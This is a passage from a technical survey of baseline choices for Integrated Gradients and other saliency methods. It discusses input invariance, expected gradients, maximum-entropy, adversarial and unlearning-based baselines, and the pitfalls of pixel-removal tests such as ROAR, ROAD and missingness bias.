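The maps agree for every shift, including the checkerboard and the cat, because the derivation does not assume that $m$ is uniform. In the two-pixel example, the black baseline $(0,0)$ becomes $(-1,-1)$. The first pixel goes from −1 to 0 and gets $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, the second stays at −1 and gets 0, and the map is $(0.5, 0)$ as before. A rough sum with few steps also gives the same map on both networks, apart from rounding, because the gradients agree at each step.

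This result is older than the experiment. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved it for the Aumann-Shapley method, the economists' version of IG, as part of a property called affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later used this property, which covers the choice of both units and zero point, to repair the argument for the straight line. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also lists it among its axioms. The property requires input, baseline and model to change together. It is in effect the defence of IG, which Sundararajan co-invented, although it was not written as a reply to Kindermans and colleagues.

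Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiment and objected that the comparison was unfair, because the black baseline moved with the data while the zero baseline stayed fixed. When Tan shifted the zero baseline too, a uniform shift of 0.5 no longer changed the map.

Tan also tried a cross-shaped shift and reported that the map changed even though the baseline had received the same shift. The map can't change if the first-layer biases cancel the cross exactly, because the identity holds for a shift of any shape, so something in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the biases. Tan's explanation relies on a curve of how uncertain the model is about plain images of each brightness, which the cross distorts. But a plain image in the new coding is an image with a cross in the old one, so the curve compares the networks on different pictures. It explains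 why a plain baseline fails after such a shift, but not why the map would change when the baseline is shifted too.

A change of units affects the gradient map but not IG. Suppose each pixel value is multiplied by a constant $c_i$ and the first-layer weights are divided by it. The derivative for that pixel shrinks by the factor $c_i$, while the pixel's distance from the rescaled baseline grows by the same factor, so the IG attribution stays the same. The gradient map uses only the derivative, so it changes. Going from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale only makes the whole map 255 times fainter, but scaling the red, green and blue channels by different amounts, a common way of preparing photographs, changes their relative importance in the map. Kindermans and colleagues tested only shifts, which don't affect gradients.

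Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is good. A uniform shift wouldn't change the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network entirely. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) traces the gradient map's success to its omission of the biases' contribution. The paper shows that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of gradient times input over all pixels, plus a contribution from the biases. In the two-pixel example, both networks output 0.6, but the pixels contribute 0.5 and the bias 0.1 in network 1, while the pixels contribute −0.2 and the bias 0.8 in network 2. Gradient times input includes only the pixels' contribution, so it differs between the networks. The gradient map includes neither contribution, and it stays the same even after a large change to a bias in the last layer, although such a change directly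 alters the output.

### Other ways to leave a model unchanged

Later researchers asked the same question about other transformations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) considers models with built-in symmetries, such as a classifier whose output stays the same when an object moves sideways.

The map should then move sideways with the object. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* found in experiments that methods with a baseline guarantee this only if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. A plain black image meets this condition because it looks the same after any sideways move, while a fixed image of random noise does not. The baseline must undergo the same transformation as the picture, which is also the rule that resolves the MNIST case.

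*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses input invariance as a formal requirement and proves that its explanations meet it because they depend only on the model's output, not on the exact pixel values.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, changes the network's weights rather than its inputs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention heads, which control how the model combines different parts of its input. Multiplying one set of weights in a head by a constant and dividing a partner set by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but alters the gradients with respect to those weights. Engineers use such gradients to choose which heads to remove from a model. Kim took two equivalent versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and removed 22 heads from each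 based on a gradient ranking. The two selections differed in four heads, and the resulting models had accuracies of 94.84% and 50.92%, the second of which is about chance. Saliency maps do not have this problem, because gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function that the network computes.

### Knowing what absence looks like in the data

The algebra shows that IG need not give different maps for the two networks, provided the analyst knows which array of numbers means "nothing here". IG's dependence on this knowledge remains a valid criticism. A black baseline gives matching maps under any coding, as long as the program really receives black. Using an array of zeros as the baseline does not, because once a program has subtracted the average colour of the training photographs, zeros represent a plain image in that colour. The map is then measured from that image without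 any warning.

Kindermans and colleagues noted that many of the methods would have passed if someone had first normalised the data to counter the shift. Subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset would do this, because the average also shifts by $m$. They regarded this as a repair for one case and called for research into reference points that would be reliable without such repairs. Morasso and colleagues complain that the 2017 paper showed the zero baseline to be unreliable without offering clear guidance on a replacement. They also cite a difficulty raised by Ancona and others: a baseline has to be a possible input, so the same value can mean either an ordinary measurement or a missing one. Recoding the baseline correctly doesn't remove this ambiguity, so a black pixel on the killer whale still gets no attribution, now in both networks.

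Some data has no natural zero to carry over, as Sun and Sundararajan noted of temperature, and some changes of coding have no exact inverse. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP, a widely used explanation method based on Shapley values, to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, replacing the exact age with one of twelve age ranges lowered the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth, although the model and method were the same and both explanations agreed with the model's prediction. In other cases the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places. Unlike adding a constant, grouping ages discards information, so adjusting the baseline can't be relied on to restore the original explanation.

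## Baselines taken from data, from the model or from the question asked

A black image may be the wrong baseline even when it is encoded correctly. Some researchers therefore take the baseline from the training images, some compute it from the model, and others choose it to fit the question the map should answer.

### Averaging over training images

Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, runs IG from many baselines and averages the results. The baselines come from a distribution $D$, usually the training images:

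$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee argue in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that someone who doesn't know a pixel's value can assume that it varies as it does in the data, instead of assuming that it is 0. If the baselines are training images, a black pixel gets no credit from those that are also black at that spot, but it can get credit from the others. The attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the model's average output over the baselines.

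A full IG run for every training image would take far too long. In practice a program draws $k$ random pairs, each consisting of a training image $x'^{(j)}$ and a position $\alpha_j$ on the line from that image to the input, and computes one gradient per pair:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha_j(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

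On the doctored digits, where the brightness of one corner encoded the class, expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner.

Expected gradients converges more slowly than IG because it has to average over images as well as positions. The error of an average over $k$ random samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients, while evenly spaced steps along a single line need about twice as many. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients came less close than IG to satisfying completeness with the same number of samples. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) tested networks trained with the help of attributions and found that, over 200 small training sets, they predicted better when each attribution used more reference samples.

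The slow convergence is only a matter of computing time. The choice of distribution is a deeper problem, because the attributions now depend on a collection of pictures instead of a single baseline picture. Sturmfels and colleagues themselves wonder whether they have "simply postponed the problem". The earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2$ shows this dependence at the input $(0,1)$, where a dark pixel and a bright pixel are both necessary. From a baseline $(a,b)$, IG gives $a(1+b)/2$ to the dark pixel and $(1-b)(2-a)/2$ to the bright one. If the two pixels vary independently across the training images, expected gradients replaces $a$ and $b$ with their averages. In a collection of dark pictures, where both averages are 0.1, the dark pixel gets 0.055 and the bright one 0.855. In a collection of bright pictures, where both averages are 0.9, the dark pixel gets 0.855 and the bright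 one 0.055.

That is still some progress, because people can understand a comparison with a typical training image. But the typical image may be a bad baseline. Working on tissue slides, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* that the average of a dataset resembles its most common class, and that a randomly drawn baseline may belong to the same class as the input, in which case the difference between them reveals little about the class.

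### Sampling baselines along the line

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* avoids the computation that random sampling requires by restricting the baselines to the line between the input $x$ and an ordinary baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It averages IG over baselines $b_s = x' + s(x - x')$, with $s$ drawn from a density $p$.

The paper proves that this average equals a single weighted integral. IG from $b_s$ collects the gradients on the part of the line between $s$ and 1. The gradient at position $\alpha$ therefore counts only for those baselines with $s \le \alpha$, and the share of such baselines is the cumulative distribution $G(\alpha)$. So

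$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so gradients near the black image get little weight. A program can compute the attributions with evenly spaced steps, using the same amount of computation as IG, and the error shrinks like $1/m$. Completeness changes because the attributions now add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the line.

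The paper also proves that sampling evenly cuts the variance of an attribution to a third if the irregularities of the gradient are modelled as independent random noise. Simulations with three small functions of three variables gave ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. The benefit is smaller than this suggests, because the attribution also shrinks. Where the gradient is constant, the weight $\alpha$ halves the attribution, while the standard deviation falls only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. For the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the attribution drops from 1 to ¼, because the output rises only on the half of the line that gets low weight.

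The method still multiplies the integral by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black $x'$, every sampled baseline is a dimmed copy of the picture, so a black pixel is black in all of them and gets zero attribution. The method changes how much each part of the line from $x'$ to $x$ counts, but someone still has to choose $x'$.

### An input that leaves the model undecided

In proposing the maximum-entropy baseline, Tan argued that black images look uninformative to people and dataset averages are uninformative relative to the data, but that neither is necessarily uninformative for the model. A network can assign much higher probabilities to some classes than to others when given a black image. In *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) tested a black image on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A uniform output would give each of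 the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1%, but VGG19 assigned 7.6% to "matchstick", 5.7% to "nematode" and 3% to "digital clock".

Tan's baseline is the input for which the predicted probabilities $p_c(x)$ have the highest entropy:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \Big(-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x)\Big).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty and is greatest when all classes are equally probable. A program finds the baseline once per model, by gradient ascent on entropy, and can then use it for every picture.

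Some evidence for the idea comes from small artificial datasets in table form, for which Tan knew which features determined the label. Tan tried every constant baseline in the valid range, and the one whose IG attributions were closest to the truth was nearly the same as the one with the highest entropy. The true attributions for pictures are unknown, so Tan used a deletion test, in which a higher score is better. The two maximum-entropy columns differ in whether every pixel of the baseline must have the same value.

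| Network and images | Max. entropy, one value | Max. entropy, free | Zero | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.272 | 0.274 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.531 | 0.493 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.390 | 0.445 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the free version is clearly the best on one network, worse than plain zeros on another and slightly worse than noise on the third. The test also favours Tan's baseline, because the test replaces removed pixels with the maximum-entropy image and measures success by entropy.

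A more basic problem is that many different images can produce nearly uniform class probabilities. Lerma and Lucas started from a black image and adjusted it to make VGG19's output more uniform, with a penalty for moving far from black. The resulting image still looked black, with values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the class probabilities now ranged only from 0.01% to 0.36%. With this baseline, IG would still give black pixels almost no attribution, because they differ from it by at most about 2% of the scale. Starting from white would presumably have caused the same problem for white pixels. In a trial on one photograph with a related method, which integrates gradients at a hidden layer, the adjusted baseline barely changed the map.

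Requiring a baseline to be neutral for the model is reasonable, but many inputs meet that requirement, and which one a search finds depends partly on where the search starts.

### Baselines reached by adversarial steps

Tan's method uses one baseline for all pictures. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. An alternative is to compute a separate baseline for each picture. This can be done with adversarial examples, which are pictures with a small, calculated change that makes a network predict the wrong class.

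*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two methods that take the baseline from the model. Boundary-based integrated gradients (IG) uses an adversarial example as the baseline for ordinary IG. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) moves the image towards another class along the steepest route, summing the gradients at each step until the prediction changes or it reaches a step limit. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), which extends the related method AttEXplore, argues that adversarial baselines remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline because the model determines them.

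Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that an adversarial baseline could leave artefacts in the attributions. A linear model shows that the worry is justified. Let $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The output falls fastest in the direction $-(3,4)/5$, so an adversarial step of length 0.5 leads to the baseline $(x_1 - 0.3,\; x_2 - 0.4)$. IG then gives $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ to the first pixel and $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ to the second. These numbers are the same for every picture. In general, a step of length $\varepsilon$ gives

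$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

which doesn't contain $x$ at all. It is never negative either, so a pixel that counts against the class looks like one that counts in its favour. With a black baseline the attributions would be $3x_1$ and $4x_2$, which do depend on what the picture shows.

Deep networks are often close to linear over short distances, so a nearby adversarial baseline should give roughly the squared gradient map. This map shows which small changes would lower the model's score. If the network is oversensitive to a faint texture that no person would notice, the adversarial step will use that texture and the map will highlight it. That would be useful to someone looking for weak points in the model, but misleading to a doctor who asks which spots in the photograph led to the diagnosis.

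Some choices are still made by hand. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, note that AGI depends on the quality of its adversarial examples and may cross class boundaries that are irrelevant to the explanation. They built a variant of AttEXplore that controls coarse shapes and fine detail in the perturbation separately. Insertion scores differed by 19% to 36% between the best and worst settings, and the best setting depended on the network.

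### UNI: making the model unlearn one prediction

UNI (unlearning-based neural interpretations) is a more elaborate attempt to derive the baseline from the model. Choi and colleagues wanted a baseline that is specific to the picture, carries less information about the class than the picture does, and adds no assumptions about colour, texture or noise beyond those already in the model. They alter the network so that it recognises the picture less well, then look for an input to which the original network responds as the altered network responds to the picture.

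The algorithm starts with the trained weights $\theta$, a picture $x$ and its label $y$. It computes the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights and takes one step uphill, which is the reverse of training:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta), y)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta), y) \rVert}.$$

With the new weights $\hat\theta$, the network is less confident about this picture. Its output $F(x;\hat\theta)$ serves as a target.

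The algorithm then returns to the original network and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the picture that reproduces the target. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\;\big\Vert\;F(x+\delta;\theta)\big),$$

a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. After every step of gradient descent, it rescales $\delta$ to a fixed length $\varepsilon$, so that the baseline stays near the picture. After $T$ steps the baseline is $x' = x + \delta$, and the last stage is ordinary IG from $x'$ to $x$ on the original network. Completeness therefore holds as usual.

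The search matches the probabilities of all classes, and Choi and colleagues explain why with a toy model made of three bell curves. After an unlearning step on one data point, the original model produces the target score for that point at four different inputs. The limit on distance leaves the two nearest. Matching each of the three curves, not just their total, then selects the input where the other two curves contribute nothing.

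They ran UNI on six ImageNet networks, four convolutional and two transformers, and compared it with IG, AGI and several other methods. They used $\eta = 1$, $T = 10$, a descent step of 0.1, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 15 integration steps. The table gives the insertion score, averaged over 10,000 images, and a fidelity score, which is the correlation between the summed attributions of a random quarter of the pixels and the drop in the network's confidence when those pixels are replaced.

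| Network | Insertion: UNI | Insertion: IG | Insertion: best rival | Fidelity: UNI | Fidelity: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 (AGI) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| EfficientNet-v2-S | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 (BlurIG) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.56 (Guided IG) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 (AGI) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.59 (BlurIG) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
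| Swin-Tiny | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.63 (BlurIG) | 0.13 | 0.09 |

BlurIG is a variant of IG that blurs the picture instead of dimming it. UNI has the best insertion score on every network, often by a wide margin, though insertion scores have their own problems. The fidelity results are less impressive because all the correlations are low and their standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages.

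Choi and colleagues also checked whether the network's confidence rises steadily along the line from the baseline to the picture, as it should if the baseline lacks the relevant features. The rank correlation between position on the line and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for IG. They then made small changes to the pictures, designed to alter the maps but not the predicted class. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, 35% to 41% stayed the same for UNI and 15% to 26% for IG. In this test, the published figures for ResNet-18 match those for Swin-Tiny for every method, which looks like a copying error.

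The results are good, but the baseline is very similar to an adversarial one in that it differs from the input by far too little to see. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. A change of Euclidean length 0.25, spread evenly over all of them, is about 0.0006 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of one grey level out of 255. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the baseline erases the important features, at least in any sense a person would recognise.

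UNI's nearby baseline also lets it use few integration steps. Choi and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with the squared distance between baseline and picture, and they report consistent maps with 1, 15 and 30 steps. With a single step, however, the sum uses only the gradient at the picture, so the map is the gradient map multiplied by $-\delta$, and the baseline may do little to address saturation.

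Choi and colleagues say that UNI removes every outside assumption and leaves only the model's own bias. This helps when the model relies on something a person would not have thought of, such as the doctored corner of a digit. But the change $\delta$ multiplies every attribution, so if a quirk of the network makes a pixel easy for the search to exploit, that pixel also looks important. The explanation still depends on the baseline, which is now determined by the model and by settings such as $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$. Users are less likely to notice the influence of these than that of a black image.

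### Different baselines for different questions

A different response is to accept that attributions depend on the baseline and to make use of this. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and the baseline can represent it. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) applied this idea to a climate model in *Carefully choose the baseline*.

Even a linear model $\sum_i w_i x_i$ has no single correct attribution. The obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, uses a baseline of zero. The general answer is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$. If the baseline is the average state, this attribution shows which departures from the average contributed to the output.

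The data came from 80 simulations of the earth's climate from 1850 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases but different chance fluctuations. A small network received a 10,512-point map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and had to predict the global mean temperature averaged over all 80. To do this well, it had to ignore passing events such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its average error was 0.068°C on ten simulations kept out of training.

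Mamalakis and colleagues then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, from four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions that contributed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | The zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
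| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a baseline of zero, the map explains why the earth is at 15.4°C and not at freezing point, and it attributes the difference to heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas, which hardly matter with the zero baseline, matter a good deal here. The polar regions contribute little even though they have warmed strongly, perhaps because temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming. The 2025 baseline contains a strong El Niño pattern that the map does not highlight, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore it.

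Deep SHAP, an explanation method that approximates Shapley values, gave almost the same maps as IG when both used the same baseline. Comparing methods with different baselines would therefore have produced disagreements unrelated to the methods. This mistake is easy to make because methods without an explicit baseline still have one, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes. For gradient times input, the baseline is zero. Climate researchers often train networks on departures from the long-term average, and in such data zero represents an average state.

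This approach seems the most honest of those considered here, because the question states the baseline and anyone can object to it. It doesn't give a unique answer, since many temperature maps would give an output of 14.1°C and each would divide the 1.3°C differently. The decision to compare with a particular period, which has a meaning outside the model, determines which map to use.

Mamalakis and colleagues argue that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classifiers, because the classes already supply the alternatives. The detector for a black beetle on a pale leaf is evidence against this, because black and white baselines gave opposite attributions.

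### Healthy tissue as the baseline

Vu and colleagues use a contrast between classes to explain classifiers that look for cancer in digital microscope slides. These images are so large that software cuts each one into patches, converts every patch into a list of features and classifies the slide from those lists. To explain why the model reports a tumour, they take the baseline from patches of 30 tumour-free slides, whereas an all-zero list of features may not correspond to any tissue.

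Their method, contrastive integrated gradients (CIG), also changes what IG integrates. It replaces the score with the squared distance between the model's raw scores $f$ at a point on the line and at the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\lVert f(\gamma(\alpha)) - f(x') \rVert^2}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x').$$

The attributions add up to $\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2$. Because of the square, the total is the same whether the evidence for a tumour rises or falls by a given amount. The map therefore shows what separates the slide from the baseline, but not whether the slide has more or less evidence for a tumour.

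Vu and colleagues score the maps by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with patches from the slide, highest-ranked first, while tracking how soon the model predicts the right class. On breast cancer slides, CIG scored 0.950 and IG scored 0.891 with one classifier. With a second, simpler classifier, CIG scored 0.965 and IG scored 0.962. CIG's largest gain over IG was on one type of lung cancer, where it scored 0.603 against 0.396. On another type, integrated decision gradients scored higher than CIG with the simpler classifier.

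These results are weak evidence about the baseline, since IG and CIG used the same one. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893 and 0.961 on the breast cancer slides, almost the same as IG. The test and the baseline also both use opposite-class patches to represent absence. The main reason to use healthy tissue is therefore that a pathologist would want to know "Why a tumour rather than healthy tissue?" Someone still has to choose whose healthy tissue to use and, for the study's three types of kidney cancer, which of the other types to compare with.

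## Replacing pixels, and the tests that depend on it

Many of the scores in the preceding sections come from deletion and insertion tests, which replace pixels and record the model's output. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ be the pixels in the order in which a saliency map ranks them, and let $R(x, S)$ be the picture $x$ after a program has replaced the pixels in the set $S$. The deletion score is

$$\mathrm{Del}(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} F\big(R(x, \{u_1, \dots, u_i\})\big).$$

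The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as the replaced region grows, and lower is better. The insertion score is the same area measured while the original pixels return, and higher is better.

The formula doesn't specify what $R$ puts in place of a pixel. Most classifiers need a number at every position, so $R$ has to fill the gap with something, such as black, grey, blur or noise. As in the ablation test of IG baselines, the output can then fall because information is missing or because the altered image is unlike the training images, and we can't tell from the output alone how much each contributes.

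### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from lost information and how much from the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels held enough information for that accuracy. Lost information can therefore explain at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost. The rest came from showing it pictures of a kind it had never seen.

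Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), applies the same idea to saliency maps. A program computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains five new networks on the result. The lower their accuracy, the more useful information there was in the pixels the map ranked highest. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets. The table gives the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed.

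| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient map | 66.75% |
| IG, black baseline | 68.20% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those that gradient maps or IG ranked highest. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random removal. Part of the problem was that pixels with large negative attributions ended up at the bottom of the ranking. When the attributions were squared, gradient maps and IG did slightly better than random. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, did far better than all the other methods.

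A drawback of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. They justify retraining with an artificial example. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

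But the fitted model does use those 12 features. All 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares fit cancels it by giving weight to the 12 that carry no signal, so replacing those 12 harms the model. ROAR measures which features contain information that some network could learn to use, whereas a saliency map should show which features one particular network uses.

### Information in the shape of the removed region

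Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the test greys it out. A retrained network can then predict the class from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

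They describe this leak with mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the picture after replacement. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who has seen $x'$, and it can offset the second. If the replacement is a flat colour that never occurs elsewhere, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and offsets none of the information leaked by the mask's shape.

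Rong and colleagues therefore designed a test, remove and debias (ROAD), that makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each one with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. With ROAD, the rankings of methods depended much less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. Retraining made so little difference that they could skip it, which cut computation by up to 99%.

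The shape of the removed region affects accuracy in another way that ROAD does not correct. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two pixel rankings that ignore the network. When they removed a random half of the pixels, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28.2%. A network can guess the content of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a single large rectangle removes most of those neighbours too.

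A map that marks compact regions thus has an advantage whether or not those regions matter to the network. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring finished maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This casts some doubt on the large lead of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture, so part of the lead may be due to the shape of the removed regions.

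### Missingness bias

Unfamiliar pictures make a network less accurate and also push its predictions towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this second effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels one after another. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and can process any number of tokens, so they could drop the tokens of the removed patches without filling in replacement pixels.

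With half of the patches black, ResNet-50 predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. It labelled a partly blackened flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These labels plausibly describe the pattern of black squares, but not the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class.

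Other colours and random noise gave much the same results for ResNet-50. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but it also removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise a photograph's class after blurring all of it.

They then tested how the bias affects explanations, using LIME, a method that switches regions of a picture off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. When they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions for two different colours overlapped barely more than two random selections would. Next they removed the top-ranked regions from pictures and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction. They compared LIME's rankings for this network, for a second copy trained from a different random start, and for ViT-S with a random ranking. All four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate,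 so the test did not distinguish real explanations from random ones. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own ranking did best and its second copy's came next, as one would hope.

Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out made the rankings distinguishable again, but this means testing a different network, as in ROAR. Such retraining changed little for ViT-S. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast. It shows masked photographs that vision transformers classify correctly with dropped tokens, while ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes.

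Dropping tokens is probably the cleanest way to remove parts of an image, but it only removes whole patches, so it can't test a map that ranks single pixels. It also can't replace methods that fade pixels gradually, because a token is either present or absent. Some of the advantage comes from the architecture, since ViT-S was less affected by the bias than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping them.

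### Eleven replacement rules

Anyone who tests a convolutional network without retraining still has to choose a replacement value for the deleted pixels. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random value on 2,000 ImageNet photographs in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023). They ranked nine saliency methods and three dummy methods, one of which was a map of random numbers. For pixel deletion on ResNet-50, some pairs of replacement values produced rankings with a Kendall correlation below 0.2, so they agreed on the order of fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods.

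A version of the test that removes patches was much more stable, with correlations above 0.85. However, both versions ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, so a test can give consistent rankings that are wrong.

*Back to the Baseline*, by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, examines this possibility in detail. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50. For the insertion test they used 14,000 maps and 11 replacement rules:

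- noise from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution
- black, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
- the picture's own mean colour
- the picture's own pixels, shuffled either nearby or across the whole picture
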